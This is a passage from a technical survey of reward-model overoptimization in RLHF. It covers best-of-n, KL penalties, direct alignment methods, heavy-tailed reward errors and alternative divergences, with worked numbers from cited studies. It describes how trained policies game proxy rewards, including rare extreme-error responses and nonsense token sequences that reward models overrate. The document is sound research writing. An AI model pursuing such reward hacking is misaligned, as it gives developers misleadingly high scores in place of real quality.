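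At the same rate, n = 1,000 would take 56 hours and reach 5.9 nats, so the last 2.5 nats would take 92% of the computation. Reaching 10 nats would take about 3,400 hours, and reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt and about 74 million GPU-hours. Because the computation grows so quickly, OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization and normally uses reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

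Best-of-n needs more samples on average than drawing responses from the initial policy until one has a proxy reward above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues analyse this stopping rule, which is equivalent to sampling only from the best fraction of the initial policy's responses. Reaching 10 nats takes about 22,000 draws on average, compared with 60,000 for best-of-n. However, if the proxy reward is normally distributed, the rule raises it by 4.14 standard deviations at 10 nats, slightly less than the 4.27 for best-of-n. It also requires choosing a threshold in advance, and some prompts may need far more draws than the average.

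Another option is to apply best-of-n to successive blocks of a response instead of the whole response. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar combinations of reward and KL with a tenth of the samples. However, the experimenter can no longer use the standard formula to convert n to nats for the whole response.

### Tilting a pool instead of picking from it

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so the size of the gap between the best response and the rest has no effect on which one it selects. Exponential tilting uses the scores themselves. A researcher can apply it to a pool of responses by weighting each one in proportion to e^(t·r), where r is its proxy reward. At t = 0 all the weights are equal, and as t grows the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring response. Unlike n, which must be a whole number, t can take any value, so a researcher can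 place points anywhere along the curve.

Aouad and colleagues tilted the same pools that they used for best-of-n. The gold reward at each t is the weighted average of the pool's gold scores, and the KL divergence from an equally weighted pool of S responses is the sum of w·ln(S·w) over the weights w. If the four responses in the earlier pool have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the results are:

| t | KL within the pool (nats) | Gold reward |
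|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.42 |

This KL differs slightly from the one in the best-of-n formula. With a very large t, tilting a pool of 8,192 puts all the weight on one response, which gives a KL of ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Best-of-8,192 picks the same response, but the formula gives 8.0 nats. The formula measures the distance from the initial policy, which could have produced a different pool with a different winner, while the tilting calculation measures the distance from this particular pool. Averaged over many pools, the within-pool KL is never lower than the KL of the procedure that the tilting imitates. On a shared axis, a tilting curve can therefore be up to a nat too far to the right of a best-of-n curve.

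*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculation to answer prompts. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(t·r). A very large t gives ordinary best-of-n, and t = 0 gives the initial policy.

Their example shows what best-of-n loses by ignoring the size of the scores. A policy has three responses, with probabilities 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Most of the possible gain comes from the third response, but best-of-2 mainly replaces the first with the second. It raises the average reward by 0.059, about two thirds of the gain from exponentially tilting the full distribution at the same KL. In their plot, best-of-n comes close to the best attainable curve only at about n = 50.

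In soft best-of-n, the number of samples alone no longer fixes the strength. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves that if rewards lie between 0 and R, its KL from the initial policy is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−tR)) )

With R = 1 and t = 2, the bound is 1.9 nats at n = 64 and never exceeds 2 nats for any n. As t goes to infinity, the bound approaches ln n, which holds for ordinary best-of-n but is about a nat looser than the standard formula.

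The same paper tested whether softer selection reduces overoptimization. The small open model OLMo-2 1B responded to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a language model judged the responses. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. The comparison varies t at a given n, so at least some of the benefit may come from optimizing less, which a smaller n would also do. Showing that soft selection is safer would require a comparison at equal KL.

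A finite pool also limits how strongly soft best-of-n can tilt the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the ideal tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(t/2)/n. With n = 1,000, this bound is 0.04 nats at t = 5, so the approximation is good, but it is 5.5 nats at t = 10, which is too large to guarantee a good approximation. They also show that this divergence shrinks no faster than 1/n in general, so strong tilting needs a very large pool.

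The pool is unlikely to contain responses that the initial policy almost never writes. Suppose a reward model has a flaw that gives one response in a million a score 8 standard deviations above average, while the other scores are normally distributed. With t = 2, the ideal tilted policy would produce such responses about 55% of the time. A pool of 8,192 has less than a 1% chance of containing even one, so on most prompts the calculation would give a KL divergence of about 2 nats from the initial policy, and the flaw would not appear. A flat or rising gold curve from best-of-n or tilting is therefore evidence only about the responses in the pool, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning can move beyond them.

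## Training steps and KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the n in best-of-n sampling, which fixes the KL divergence in advance. The easiest quantity to record is the number of training steps, which Yang and colleagues used for their medical questions.

### What a training step does

Each round of PPO makes several updates to the policy's weights, so a "step" can mean either a round or an update. Coste and colleagues used 256 responses per round, split them into batches of 32 and went through them four times, which makes 32 updates per round. Their runs lasted 3,000 steps, which would take 768,000 responses if steps are rounds and 24,000 if they are updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by counting samples. Its PPO runs on summarization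 lasted 300,000 samples.

Runs with the same number of samples can move a policy by very different amounts. A higher learning rate makes each update larger. A bigger batch makes the estimated direction of improvement less noisy, so successive updates cancel each other less.

Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by 10 changes little, because the usual optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason why rescaling their reward models probably had no effect on reinforcement learning. The scale does matter with a KL penalty. If all rewards become 10 times as large, a penalty with a β of 0.05 has the same effect as one with a β of 0.005 had before.

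The number of steps needed also depends on the sizes of the models. Coste and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 6,000 for their largest reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, because the policy improved more slowly against it. *GOPO* (2026), which proposes training on the ranking of responses' rewards, reports that at the same learning rate, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters needed about half as many steps to reach the KL divergence that the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached in 500. It therefore stops every run at the same KL divergence instead of the same step. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, a 6-billion-parameter policy moved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one in the same number of steps.

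### KL grows with the square of the step count

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches 2.5 nats after 1,000 steps would be at about 10 nats after 2,000 and 40 after 4,000. In best-of-n sampling, doubling n adds only about 0.69 nats, so reaching 40 nats would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ samples per prompt.

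KL grows with the square of the number of steps, which suggests that successive updates push the policy in much the same direction. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, so the policy's distance from its start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Because KL grows with the square of that distance, it would then grow in proportion to the number of steps.

In a single run without a penalty, the step count is therefore roughly proportional to √KL, so plotting gold reward against steps gives the same shape as plotting it against √KL, with the horizontal axis rescaled. With a large enough penalty, KL levels off while training continues. Gold reward then forms a long plateau when plotted against steps, but the same points form a small cluster when plotted against KL.

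### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning (PPO) with best-of-n, using the same policy size and range of reward models. Reinforcement learning needed far more nats of KL than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to lower it again. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step changes the policy produced by the previous step.

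Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling on reward gain at a given KL, while reinforcement learning can fall far below it by also changing things that don't affect the reward, such as length. Coste and colleagues print answers from both methods to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The best-of-n answer is one sentence, while the PPO policy, trained against a single reward model, names the right airport and then repeats, in slightly different words, that it is a major hub. Since KL adds up over tokens, the repetition probably adds KL without making the answer better.

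Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, but they still differ. At first, reinforcement learning has a larger proxy-gold gap, so it needs a greater rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later it reaches a higher peak in gold reward. Gao and colleagues cut off the reinforcement learning curves at a proxy reward of 1.6 to keep the plot readable.

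### Proxy reward as a scale of optimization strength

Proxy reward has some advantages as a measure of optimization strength. It is the quantity that the optimizer increases, and a researcher can compute it for any method without knowing the probabilities that the initial policy assigns to responses. It also doesn't rise when a policy changes in ways that the reward model ignores, such as opening every answer with "Certainly".

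It can also be used to test the noise-only case from the first section, in which gold reward must keep rising with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward peak and then fall, so they concluded that either the noise violates the assumptions of that case or another kind of Goodhart's law applies.

Proxy reward is a circular measure of optimization because it includes the error that the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose two reward models score the same trained policy, whose answers have become longer and slightly better, raising gold reward by 1. One model's score rises by 1, while the other's rises by 3 because it overrates length. The second model's scale would then show three times as much optimization for the same policy. Runs against a more exploitable reward model therefore appear more heavily optimized.

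The circularity also affects the gap between proxy and gold reward. Once gold reward levels off, each extra unit of proxy reward widens the gap by one unit, whichever optimizer produced it. Two methods can therefore look alike on this part of the plot simply because proxy reward contributes to both axes.

Which part of a run involved the most optimization can also depend on whether it is measured by proxy reward or KL. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer is a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it is a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and at n = 30,000, it is a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

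| Change in n | Added KL (nats) | Added proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 100 to 30,000 | 5.7 | 0.06 |

Most of the optimization comes after n = 100 when measured by KL, but nearly all of it comes before n = 100 when measured by proxy reward. Averaging over many prompts gives much smoother curves than the erratic ones for single prompts, but the KL and proxy reward scales can still compress different parts of the curve.

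### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty sets a limit on how far a policy will move. Training stops changing the policy when another nat of KL would add less than β to the average proxy reward. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy for a given β has a KL divergence of

KL = s² / (2β²)

With s = 1, the limit is 12.5 nats for β = 0.2, 50 nats for β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats for β = 0.01. The last is so large that the penalty would hardly affect a typical run. Real reward models and training algorithms don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows how strongly the limit depends on β and on the spread of the rewards.

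Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several KL penalties. At a given KL, a larger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. For gold reward, a larger penalty only made the run settle sooner, so they describe its effect as equivalent to early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they set its coefficient, β, to zero in their other experiments.

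They also warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and that they mostly used default settings for PPO. These settings might matter partly because of how training divides the KL penalty among tokens. Each token has its own share of the penalty, while the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

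PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens with a discount, which was 0.95 per token in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. A token 100 places before the end directly receives only 0.6% of any difference between the final reward and the value function's prediction, but it receives its own KL penalty in full. The value function is meant to compensate by predicting the reward earlier in the response. Until it does, the penalty can outweigh the reward at early tokens, so the result may depend on how quickly the value function learns.

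PPO's objective also implicitly penalizes KL divergence from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they say they don't know why.

Coste and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons with 25% label noise and varied the KL penalty. With a single reward model, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced performance. Early stopping would do the same if the run ended before gold reward peaked, so this finding doesn't by itself contradict the early-stopping result. The two would conflict only if the heavily penalized policy had a higher gold reward than an unpenalized policy at the same KL, and the lower performance is not evidence of that.

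Their other result is harder to explain as early stopping of an otherwise unchanged run. They trained policies against an ensemble of five reward models, using either the lowest score or the average score minus a term for disagreement. With these scores, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization without notably reducing performance. This is probably because an ensemble's score rises less where its members disagree. Another nat of KL divergence then adds little reward, so even a small penalty can outweigh the gain.

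Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit from larger penalties. They compare the best policy under the gold reward with the best policy under the proxy, at the same penalty. The gap depends on the inverse of the penalty and on the proxy's mean squared error. The result assumes that the proxy's errors average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a systematic bias toward long answers. It is compatible with the early-stopping result because it compares policies at the same penalty, not at the same KL.

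Changing the reference point of the penalty can matter as much as changing its size. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and measured its win rate against reference summaries, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They periodically retrained the proxy, giving more weight to comparisons that resembled the current policy's responses. After each retraining, they penalized KL from the policy at that point instead of from the initial policy. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point without retraining the proxy gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement.

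Moving the reference point weakens the penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues checked whether tuning β would work as well. Tuning improved ordinary PPO's gold score, but PPO still had a worse trade-off between KL and gold score than the full method. The standard penalty was probably stopping these runs too early. A penalty measured from a recent policy also doesn't show how far the policy has moved from the initial one. If three stages each move the policy 3 nats in the same direction, and √KL adds up across stages, as Gao and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, the policy ends 27 nats from where it started.

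These comparisons rest on few runs. Ackermann and colleagues used one random seed for their tests of the reference point and β. Over three seeds, their ordinary PPO averaged 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so differences of a few points may be noise. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient to get policies at different KL divergences and plotted their final reward-model scores. The scores didn't rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training. A careful test of the early-stopping result would need several runs at each penalty.

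### Ten nats in one experiment, 150 in another

OpenAI typically saw the true objective start to fall at a KL of 10 nats, far below the KL that other experiments report. Most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, and they cut off their plots at that point because some runs went further. Ackermann and colleagues, who also worked on summarization, plot gold score against KL out to about 80 nats.

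Part of the difference may come from the estimator. Coste and colleagues use half the average of the squared log ratio instead of the plain average of the log ratio. The two agree only when the log ratios are small and the policies are close. For the three-token response in the KL section, the plain estimate was 0.69 nats. The squared version gives 0.24 if computed on the whole response, but 1.20 if computed per token and summed.

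Their formula doesn't specify whether it applies to tokens or whole responses, which matters a great deal at high KL. If it applies to whole responses, a value of 150 means that the true KL is at most √300, or about 17 nats, because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. The gap between OpenAI's figure and theirs could then be mostly a difference in units. If the formula applies to tokens, there is no such limit, and the total KL over an answer of up to 256 tokens could be large.

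The models, reward models, amounts of label noise and answer lengths also differ. A developer who stopped training at 10 nats based on OpenAI's evidence might therefore stop far too early or too late. The KL at which gold reward peaks is useful only for runs with the same estimator and a similar set-up.

### Direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilting of the initial one, so β times the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and initial policies can serve as its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method, puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to predict people's choices.

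The coefficient β controls how far the policy moves. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the rewards of responses A and B differed by 1. With β = 0.5, the log ratios of A and B must differ by 2. With β = 0.1, they must differ by 10, so the odds of A against B must be about 22,000 times as high as under the initial policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, varied optimization strength by changing β. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of size and method. The methods were DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses; and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. They also evaluated four checkpoints during the single pass through the data.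 They measured gold reward as the win rate against the dataset's human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts per policy.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Policies with a small β, which could move furthest from the reference policy, often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the training data and then got worse while KL kept growing. IPO reached lower KL than the other methods at the same β and overoptimized less. A win rate of 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be noise. The overall rise and fall is much stronger evidence of overoptimization because it appeared across methods and model sizes, and in a different model trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

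Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues use for reinforcement learning to these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so most of the improvement came from using √KL instead of KL. The win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, but they don't favor the formula over the quadratic in √KL.

Because there is no separate proxy reward, these experiments can show a peak in quality but not a proxy-gold gap in the usual sense. Two obvious substitutes, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting choices, had no clear relationship with the win rate within each model size. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of how training can move a policy towards responses that nobody has compared while the loss stays the same. Suppose the data contain one comparison that prefers A to B, another that prefers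 B to A, and none that include C. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has the same DPO loss as one that always gives C.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) explains why the coefficient β restrains direct alignment algorithms less than it restrains reinforcement learning. Near the initial policy, the training loss splits approximately into a term that favors the preferred responses and a term that penalizes squared differences in log ratios. If the responses came from the current policy, the second term would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. In practice they come from the initial policy, so the match worsens as the current policy moves away from it. In an example with four possible responses, the directions of the second term and the KL penalty agreed closely for large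 β but diverged quickly for small β, and could become opposed.

Comparing these methods with PPO at an equal number of training samples can therefore be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO got worse with longer training on summarization, so they report DPO's results after 100,000 samples and PPO's after 300,000. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 64.8% for DPO and 47.3% for PPO. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, it was 43.7% for DPO and 62.9% for PPO.

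## Heavy-tailed errors and distances other than KL

The gain from K nats is at most √(2K) standard deviations if extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. This limit fails if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. A policy can then have an average proxy reward in the thousands and a KL close to zero, even though its answers are no better than the initial policy's.

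### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability Pr(X > x) for large values of x. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which means that

e^(ax) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

A tail that isn't heavy is called light. The normal distribution has a light tail, and the probability of a value more than 10 standard deviations above average is about 1 in 10²³. An error that exceeds x with probability x⁻² has a heavy tail. On average, it exceeds 10 once in 100 responses and 1,000 once in a million.

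Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavy tail removes the protection of a KL limit. Let Q be the distribution of proxy reward under the initial policy, with a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with

mean of P > M and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε

The proof moves a small probability, c/t, to rewards above t. This raises the mean by at least about c, and the KL is at most about

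(c/t) · ( −ln Pr(X > t) )

With a heavy tail, −ln Pr(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows but the gain does not. This holds for any c.

A language model can make the same change by reweighting its responses based only on their reward. All responses with a reward above t become more likely by one factor, and all others become less likely by another. The KL between the two policies then equals the KL between the two reward distributions.

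If true quality has a light tail, its average barely changes when the KL is close to zero. Proxy reward can then rise without limit while average quality stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

### A worked example

As an example that is not from their paper, suppose the proxy's error is unrelated to quality and exceeds t with probability t⁻², for t of 1 or more. The initial policy then gives a response with an error above one million once in 10¹² responses. A new policy gives such a response once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before.

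The rare responses, those with an error above one million, have become a billion times as likely, so their log probability ratio is 20.7. The KL is 0.001 × 20.7, minus 0.001 for the other responses, or about 0.02 nats. The rare responses have an average error of two million, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 2,000. True quality doesn't change. Even if the rare responses were all 10 standard deviations worse than average, average quality would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations.

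Moving further into the tail gives more reward for less KL:

| Error threshold | Share of responses above it | KL (nats) | Rise in mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10 million | 0.000005 | 20 million |

This isn't possible when the error is normally distributed. In that case −ln Pr(X > t) grows like t²/2, with t in standard deviations, so moving a probability of c/t beyond t requires a KL divergence of about ct/2 nats, which increases with t. Putting a probability of 0.001 on errors above one million standard deviations would take about 500 million nats. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, no reweighting can raise the mean error by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

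### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. With a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing, so quality could still improve. They are more worried about runs that cap the KL or adjust the penalty to keep the KL near a target. Once proxy reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL limit gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

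Such a policy is also hard to reach by sampling. In the example, a run of 300,000 samples from the initial policy would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of drawing even one response with an error above one million, so training would have to reach the policy through less extreme responses. The resulting policy would be easy to detect in a log of rewards, but not by reading a few dozen answers, because 999 in 1,000 would be ordinary.

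Heavy-tailed errors also undermine methods that use a lot of KL. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. In the example, if quality is normally distributed, a threshold of one million gives a KL of 27.6 nats but improves average quality by only two millionths of a standard deviation. Average quality does improve at lower thresholds, so its curve has a peak but never falls below its starting value.

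### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also generated 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens with Llama 7B-chat and scored these with Starling.

Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

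An automated search also found token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. If reward were normally distributed, keeping only the highest-scoring ordinary responses would raise the average by almost five standard deviations for the same KL.

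This is decent evidence that these reward models have light tails on ordinary text, but weak evidence about trained policies. A sample of 16,000, like the pools used for best-of-n, would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one response in a million. Even moderate optimization can reach beyond the sample, because a KL of 10 nats can mean keeping only one response in 22,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

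Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, later trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt, so the policy could exploit sequences that make no sense as text. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards had a fatter upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, and a fatter tail than normal isn't necessarily heavy in the strict sense, but the experiment shows that a reward model's tail depends on which responses a policy can reach.

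Light tails alone don't make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without bound as the penalty shrinks if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward, their measure of quality, fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, though they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

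In their example of dependence between quality and error, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Strong selection then favors overrated middling responses over excellent ones. They state that average quality tends to 0, whereas the calculation gives 1, but in either case it stops improving.

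### Chi-squared divergence and visited states

KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so very large ratios can add little to it. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the optimized policy's responses and subtracts 1. In the example, a billion-fold ratio on 1 response in 1,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of one million and a KL of 0.02.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to bound the loss of true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the initial policy. They measure the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. If gains are in standard deviations under the initial policy, then

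gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain because the lower bound is negative.

The bound holds because the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − r², and changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a version of this inequality for any quantity with a finite mean square. The error in the worked example has infinite variance, so the bound doesn't apply there, but it would if the tail were t⁻³.

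Comparing the states that policies reach, and not only their actions, matters when small changes in actions add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a policy for saving money on insulin. The policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the initial policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the difference between action distributions, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee that true reward improves in every environment.

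The table compares penalties in four simulated environments by median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Initial policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
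| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all the benefit came from measuring states instead of actions. In the gridworld, most of it came from using chi-squared instead of KL. A developer couldn't choose the best penalty strength this way without knowing the true reward, although chi-squared and state-based penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths.

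For a chatbot, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL between visited states and actions equals the KL between action distributions. That leaves the choice between KL and chi-squared, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 70-million-parameter proxy. The median gold reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the initial policy. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the initial policy 52.8% of the time and the KL policies 51.5%. The difference in reliability was larger, as one of the five KL runs collapsed to a win rate of 11.9% while every chi-squared run stayed near 53%. With five runs each, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

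### Rényi divergence and coverage

The Rényi divergence of order α is a family of distances that includes both KL and a form of chi-squared:

D_α = ln( average of (π(y)/π₀(y))^α over the initial policy's responses ) / (α − 1)

It approaches KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the worked example:

| Order | Divergence (nats) | Does a fixed limit on it bound the mean error? |
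|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.02 | No |
| 2 | 13.8 | No |
| 3 | 17.3 | Yes |
| Infinite | 20.7 | Yes |

The last column follows from a standard inequality, which requires the average of the error raised to the power α/(α − 1) to be finite. For a t⁻² tail, that average is finite only when the order α is above 2. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for every order above 1, but only for tails that shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws such as t⁻². Their bound also stays above zero when the policies are identical.

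They also tested the idea with GRPO, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and a larger reward model as gold. To create heavier tails, they raised each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. Gold reward then rose and collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. All runs used the same coefficient, and for any given policy these Rényi penalties are at least as large as the KL penalty. The Rényi runs may therefore have done better partly because they stayed closer to the initial policy, which a larger KL coefficient would also have achieved.

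Other work combines distances. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes earlier research in which a mixed chi-squared penalty reduced overoptimization compared with KL. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives the solution for a penalty that adds KL and chi-squared, in which the ratio w = π(y)/π₀(y) satisfies ln w + w = scaled reward minus a constant. With KL alone, the left side is only ln w. If the right side is 20, KL alone makes the response 485 million times as likely as it was under π₀, and the combined penalty makes it 17 times as likely.

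Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the initial policy. In the worked example, the initial policy's mean error is 2, so the mean error under best-of-n is at most 2n. This cap doesn't prevent smaller losses from poor coverage, where the initial policy gives little probability to responses that another policy favors. A common measure of coverage is the ratio of the other policy's probability to the initial policy's, averaged over the other policy's responses, which equals 1 + χ².

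*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least 0.168 · √n · ε, where ε measures the reward model's error. At n = 1,024 the shortfall is at least 5.4ε. Rare responses make this possible. If the initial policy gives a response with probability 3/n, the reward model can overrate it by √(n/3) · ε while adding only ε² to its mean squared error. Yet n draws include that response about 95% of the time.

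Correcting the reward model is an alternative to changing the distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the proxy to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. PPO on the ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the paper reports that PPO on the pessimistic proxy needed no penalty. If that holds more widely, whether a high KL is a warning sign depends on the reward model.

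### What each distance costs to estimate

KL takes few samples to estimate because the log ratios it averages vary moderately. For example, if exponential tilting of a normally distributed reward reaches a KL of 10 nats, the log ratios have a standard deviation of 4.5, so 1,000 responses give a standard error of 0.14 nats.

The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million. Half of it comes from responses with a log ratio above 30, which are about 1 in 260,000 of the policy's responses, so an estimate from 1,000 responses would almost always be far too low. Coverage has the same problem, and Rényi divergences of orders above 2 depend on even rarer responses. Best-of-n avoids the problem because its ratio is at most n, which is known without sampling.

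State-based distances need an extra model because, in most environments, nobody can write down the probability of reaching a state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell whether a state and action came from the optimized or the initial policy, and its output estimates the log ratio of their probabilities under the two policies. They collect new data from both policies and update the network in every round. To keep training stable, they clip the network's contribution to the reward and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. In the worked example, discarding those values would remove nearly all the one-in-1,000 responses and reduce the estimate from a million to about zero.

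The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, and that many alternatives disappeared in the next round of research. An experimenter who keeps KL can still record the highest reward and the largest log ratio in each sample, since the log ratios are already computed to estimate KL. In the worked example, a sample of 5,000 responses would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time.

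## The capability of the optimizer

KL, chi-squared and the other distances measure how far an optimized policy has moved from its initial policy, but not how capable the initial policy was. Policies with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters can both be 10 nats from their starting points and still exploit the same proxy in different ways. Capability is therefore a second axis of optimization strength, which researchers usually vary by changing the number of parameters in the policy.

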